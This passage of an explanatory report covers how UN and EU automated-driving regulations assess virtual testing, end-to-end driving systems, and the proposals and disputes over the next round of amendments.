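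The EU's assessment suits a simulator with named physical settings. A tester can vary the fog density in a game engine and compare the results with those from a fog chamber, but a Gaussian reconstruction has no single setting for fog. Each street is also reconstructed as a separate model from its own drive, so good results for one street do not guarantee good results for another.

Some of the requirements still work well. For a reconstruction, the manufacturer could limit the permitted envelope to, for example, one metre from the recorded path and support that limit with real images taken at that distance. This would allow many braking tests but exclude a full lane change. For generated scenes, the regulation requires random models to be exactly repeatable. A developer can usually achieve this by storing the random numbers, the software version and the hardware settings.

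Other requirements are harder to meet. A generated street has no exact solution to check it against, and an image can be repeatable but still differ from the requested layout. The manufacturer would have to check the content of the images as well as their realism. It should also check whether the generator and the perception network were trained on the same recordings, because familiar streets could make the network look better than it is.

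Wayve, which develops end-to-end driving systems and contributed to ISO/PAS 34506, considers a single international standard essential for trust in virtual tests. Its policy lead, Daniel Quirke, told Highways News that the company hopes the specification will develop "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". Wayve has a commercial interest in wider acceptance of these methods, but his comment suggests that the first edition does not fully cover them.

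End-to-end driving systems raise similar difficulties. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine these systems' limited transparency and the difficulty of reproducing their behaviour and finding causes after an accident. It suggested identifying the issues first and deciding on amendments later. China published draft guidance on testing end-to-end systems in November, with comments due by 10 December.

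### Disputes over the next version

Suppliers mostly welcome the UN rules. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), the European suppliers' association CLEPA values the freedom to use different technical solutions and expects a clearer route to market for perception systems and validation tools. The motoring federation FIA is more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

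A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Two authorities could therefore assess the same claim differently, although each would have to recognise the other's approval. A guidance document is meant to make their practice more uniform, but it is not binding.

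The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would regulate how companies handle data, train networks and control changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not have to re-approve the model after each update. This would make frequent improvements practical, but it would leave the company to judge whether an update is an improvement. *ContinualDrive* showed that a release check based on average path error can approve updates that make the driving worse. The proposal would be safer if it specified which tests an update must pass before release.

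Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly asked WP.29 in November to authorise at least two rounds of amendments. They aim to submit the first drafts by January 2028 and the last by January 2029. The European Commission has listed open points on credibility and testing for this work. GlobalAutoRegs reports that participants in a separate discussion about replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN rules had yet to settle credibility levels, how to treat uncertainty and how large safety margins should be.
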